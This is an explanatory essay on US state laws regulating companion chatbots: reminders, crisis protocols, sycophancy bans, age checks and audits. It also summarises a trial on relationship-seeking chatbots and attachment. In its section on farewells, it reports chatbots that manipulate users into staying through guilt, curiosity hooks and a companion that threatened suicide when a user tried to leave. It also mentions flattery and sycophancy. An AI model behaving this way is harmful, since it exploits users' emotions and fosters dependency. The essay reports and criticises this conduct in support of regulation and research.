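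SB 1119 contains a counterpart to the confidentiality message. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator must tell the child that the parent may hear about signs of danger. This is only fair to the child, but it may also discourage some teenagers from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

New York operators could put all four messages in one notice, as long as the required fact stays clear and conspicuous, but people are less likely to read a long notice. Operators could keep the notice short and varied by always showing a brief "not human" statement and rotating the other three messages beside it.

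### What happens when someone mentions suicide

A crisis protocol directs users to other help in response to what they write, whereas a periodic reminder appears at set intervals. According to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve state laws require a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot, and several extend it to other dangers, such as violence or eating disorders.

New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then to refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). This leaves open what should happen if the user ignores the referral and continues the conversation.

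The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) addresses that case. It requires an operator to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal thoughts and to stop the chatbot from encouraging them. The operator must first refer the user to 988 with a link, or to a youth helpline staffed by peers if it identifies the user as under 25. If the user continues to express such thoughts, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise.

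The law leaves the type of intervention open, so it might be a direct connection to a counsellor, a few questions about immediate danger, or a gentler second attempt at the referral. In Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026), Dwight Holton, who runs the crisis-line operator Lines for Life, said the bill is meant to turn a moment of crisis into one "of intervention, of hope". A phone number alone may not do that for someone who has already decided not to call.

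Detecting risk is harder than the laws suggest. Colorado's draft lists acceptable ways to measure it, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from a common depression questionnaire. Clinicians use these tools by asking people set questions, which is different from inferring the answers from a chat about song lyrics, a bad day or a character in a story.

Even accurate software would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 90, miss ten, and wrongly flag 999. These numbers are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber correct flags when a detector looks for something rare. For most of the people wrongly flagged, a referral would be a small nuisance. For someone who was only trying to talk about grief, it could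 feel like the rejection that some users describe after a scripted refusal.

SB 1119 goes further for children. An operator that believes a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must alert a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or both. It can notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. A parental alert could have mattered to a family like Juliana Peralta's, which did not know what she was telling her chatbot. But an operator may know very little about a child's home when it judges whether contacting a parent is safe.

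### California and New York restrict the chatbot itself

California and New York have passed laws that regulate how chatbots behave with users under 18. California lawmakers named theirs, SB 1119, Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. New York followed with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28. The details below come from the text of SB 1119 and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

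| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to feel emotion | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Banned |
| Relationships | Reasonable measures against romantic interest, claims of a special bond and encouraging emotional reliance | Ban on implying any personal relationship |
| Praise | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Ban on flattery and sycophancy |
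| Memory of earlier chats | Off by default, with an exception for safety | Ban on using personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Periodic reminders | Required, with no fixed interval | Existing three-hour rule still applies |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |
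| Start of these duties | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

California's time limits make its old reminder almost irrelevant. A 16-year-old who started chatting at 7 p.m. would have to stop at 8, two hours before the first three-hour reminder. Only a parent with a linked account can lift the limit.

The main objection to New York's law is that operators may not know what it prohibits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

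If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that her dog has died, replying "I'm so sorry" might suggest that the chatbot feels emotion. "How are you coping?" might count as an unsolicited question about her emotions that goes beyond a direct response. With $25,000 at stake, an operator might have the chatbot offer only a list of pet bereavement services. New York's definition also covers general-purpose chatbots, so this could happen to a girl using ChatGPT for help with homework.

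More seriously, the memory rule could stop a chatbot from taking earlier warning signs into account. If the girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and writes something ambiguous on Tuesday, the chatbot should consider both messages. California allows operators to keep information necessary for a child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception. An operator might argue that a separate safety monitor is not a feature of the companion, but an explicit exception would be better than relying on that argument.

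Both laws also affect adults, because operators must work out who is a child. In New York, an operator may offer the prohibited features only to users it has identified as adults by an approved method. In California, operators must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult who doesn't want to prove their age could lose a companion's warmth or memory, and people with the most private conversations may be the most reluctant to identify themselves.

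The states have tried to limit this problem. For apps, California relies mainly on an age bracket passed on by the phone's operating system, as Eichen and Leong explain. People who use a web browser may need another method, such as a facial scan or identity document. New York requires operators to offer a choice of methods, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately afterwards. Colorado's draft creates a different privacy problem because it expects operators to reassess users' ages by analysing their private chats for signs such as frequent talk of high school.

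### How much does a chatbot's behaviour matter?

These restrictions assume that the way a chatbot behaves affects how attached people become to it. A British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provides good evidence for this. In the trial, 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion, claiming experiences and showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned people to a version and to either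 emotional topics or British politics. About 89% of participants finished.

People who used the warmer versions reported feeling 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones. They also felt better understood (by 10 points) and wanted AI companionship in future more strongly (by 6). They rated the warmer versions more engaging too, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

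The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing), and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Their effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was also not statistically significant. For the average user, a less relationship-seeking chatbot therefore reduced attachment without measurably harming wellbeing, which is roughly what lawmakers want.

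The researchers also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more showed this pattern. When a warmer version was combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern is statistical, not a diagnosis, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

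The topic also had its own effect. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This is better evidence for the last step of the commentary's argument about confiding than the year-long survey of Character.AI users, but it still doesn't show that a reminder makes anyone confide.

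Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, which people may have found excessive. The typical model released in 2025 was already close to that peak. A rule that only removed the most extravagant displays of affection could therefore make a companion more appealing and increase attachment. Making a chatbot very cold also has a drawback. Of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

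Another 1,506 people in the trial had just one conversation with the chatbot. A month later, those who had talked to a warmer version had no greater wish for AI companionship than the others. An experiment with a single chat would therefore have missed the effect. Most experiments on AI labels consisted of a single chat, so they may also have missed effects that appear only after repeated conversations.

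### When a chatbot won't let people leave

Chatbots can also encourage attachment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and his team examined 1,200 chatbot farewells and found manipulative tactics in more than a third, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. Some replies aroused curiosity by hinting that the chatbot had more to tell the user. Others played on guilt, such as "I exist solely for you." People who received these messages stayed longer and disclosed more. The commentary raises the concern that reminders could make people confide more, but here people did so in response to the chatbot's own behaviour.

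For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into continuing and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited participants online, partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is.

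A reminder is a weak response to such a threat. The user may know that the companion can't die and still feel terrible. It makes more sense to stop the chatbot from sending the message.

Under Oregon's law, when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or other attempts to arouse guilt. The rule may not cover a teasing "before you go", which arouses curiosity rather than guilt. SB 1119 seems more likely to cover it, because its wording includes discouraging a child from taking breaks. Neither rule would have protected Chen and Hiniker's participants, who were all adults at the time of their relationships.

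Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, wants broader regulation that covers all users. She thinks current laws focus too much on disclosure, when "the bigger danger" is attachment. Her model is family law, which protects people in intimate relationships with unequal power. She would have regulators ask, among other things, whether a product's design lets people detach from it.

### Do the alternatives meet the commentary's standard?

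Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise lawmakers for requiring reminders without evidence that they help, and without considering that they might hurt. We should also ask whether there is evidence that the alternatives help, and whether they might hurt.

The best evidence is for making chatbots less relationship-seeking, because the British trial measured both attachment and wellbeing. But its participants were ordinary adults who started with a new chatbot and used the same version for a month, whereas New York's law will change companions that teenagers already have. On January 1, a 15-year-old's companion of two years may stop telling her that it missed her. This would resemble Replika's 2023 update and could easily upset her more than a reminder would. Operators could reduce the shock by warning users and making the change gradually.

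Stopping chatbots from using manipulative farewells carries less risk. De Freitas's findings suggest that these tactics work, and a user who types "good night" and gets "good night" back loses very little. This protection should cover adults as much as children.

California's time limits are a much stronger intervention than a reminder, and they can also take effect at a bad moment. A child might reach the one-hour limit while describing abuse or suicidal thoughts, and SB 1119 doesn't clearly allow the conversation to continue. The lawsuit over the New York girl who lost access to Character.AI can't show that a one-hour limit is dangerous, but people who worry about badly timed reminders have at least as much reason to worry about cutting a child off at the wrong moment.

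Crisis protocols deserve some leeway, because doing nothing when a user mentions suicide is hard to defend. But operators still need to know which responses work. Oregon's annual reports will count referrals, but a high count could mean that the software is identifying people in danger or interrupting people who aren't. The count won't show whether people called the helpline, or whether they felt dismissed and stopped talking.

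SB 1119 comes closest to requiring such tests. By 2028, operators must check with samples of children and parents that the safety features it requires are easy to find and use. Independent auditors must later document how operators tested whether their protections work. The law doesn't explicitly require anyone to check whether a protection also upsets children, the question the commentary raises about reminders.

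### What companies could publish

Outside researchers will learn little from those audits. An operator only has to publish a "high-level summary", and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, but the final law does not. The first audits are due by 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including many that specialise in companion chatbots, are exempt until 2032.

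The proposal that Laestadius described to Kokal goes further. Companies would share their data with researchers and commit to publishing the results, whatever they were. That commitment matters because a company that earns money from long chats has an incentive to publish evidence that reminders made people miserable, and might withhold evidence that reminders helped them log off.

Colorado's draft gives companies a modest incentive to test their safeguards. Whether a product encourages emotional dependence would affect its eligibility for certain exemptions. In judging this, the state would consider whether the operator tests its reminders and its prompts to seek support from other people, and whether these still work after the model changes. The draft doesn't list publishing the results as a factor.

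An operator could use the differences between state laws to run a good experiment. California requires no periodic reminders for adults, so an operator there could randomly assign consenting adults to receive no reminders, one every three hours, or one at the first calm moment after three hours. In New York, where every user must get the notice, the operator could compare wordings. Researchers could record how soon people logged off, whether they returned the next day, and how lonely or hopeless they felt, and agree in advance to stop if one group did clearly worse. The operator would need to publish its plan before the first reminder appeared, so that it could not quietly drop an unwelcome result.
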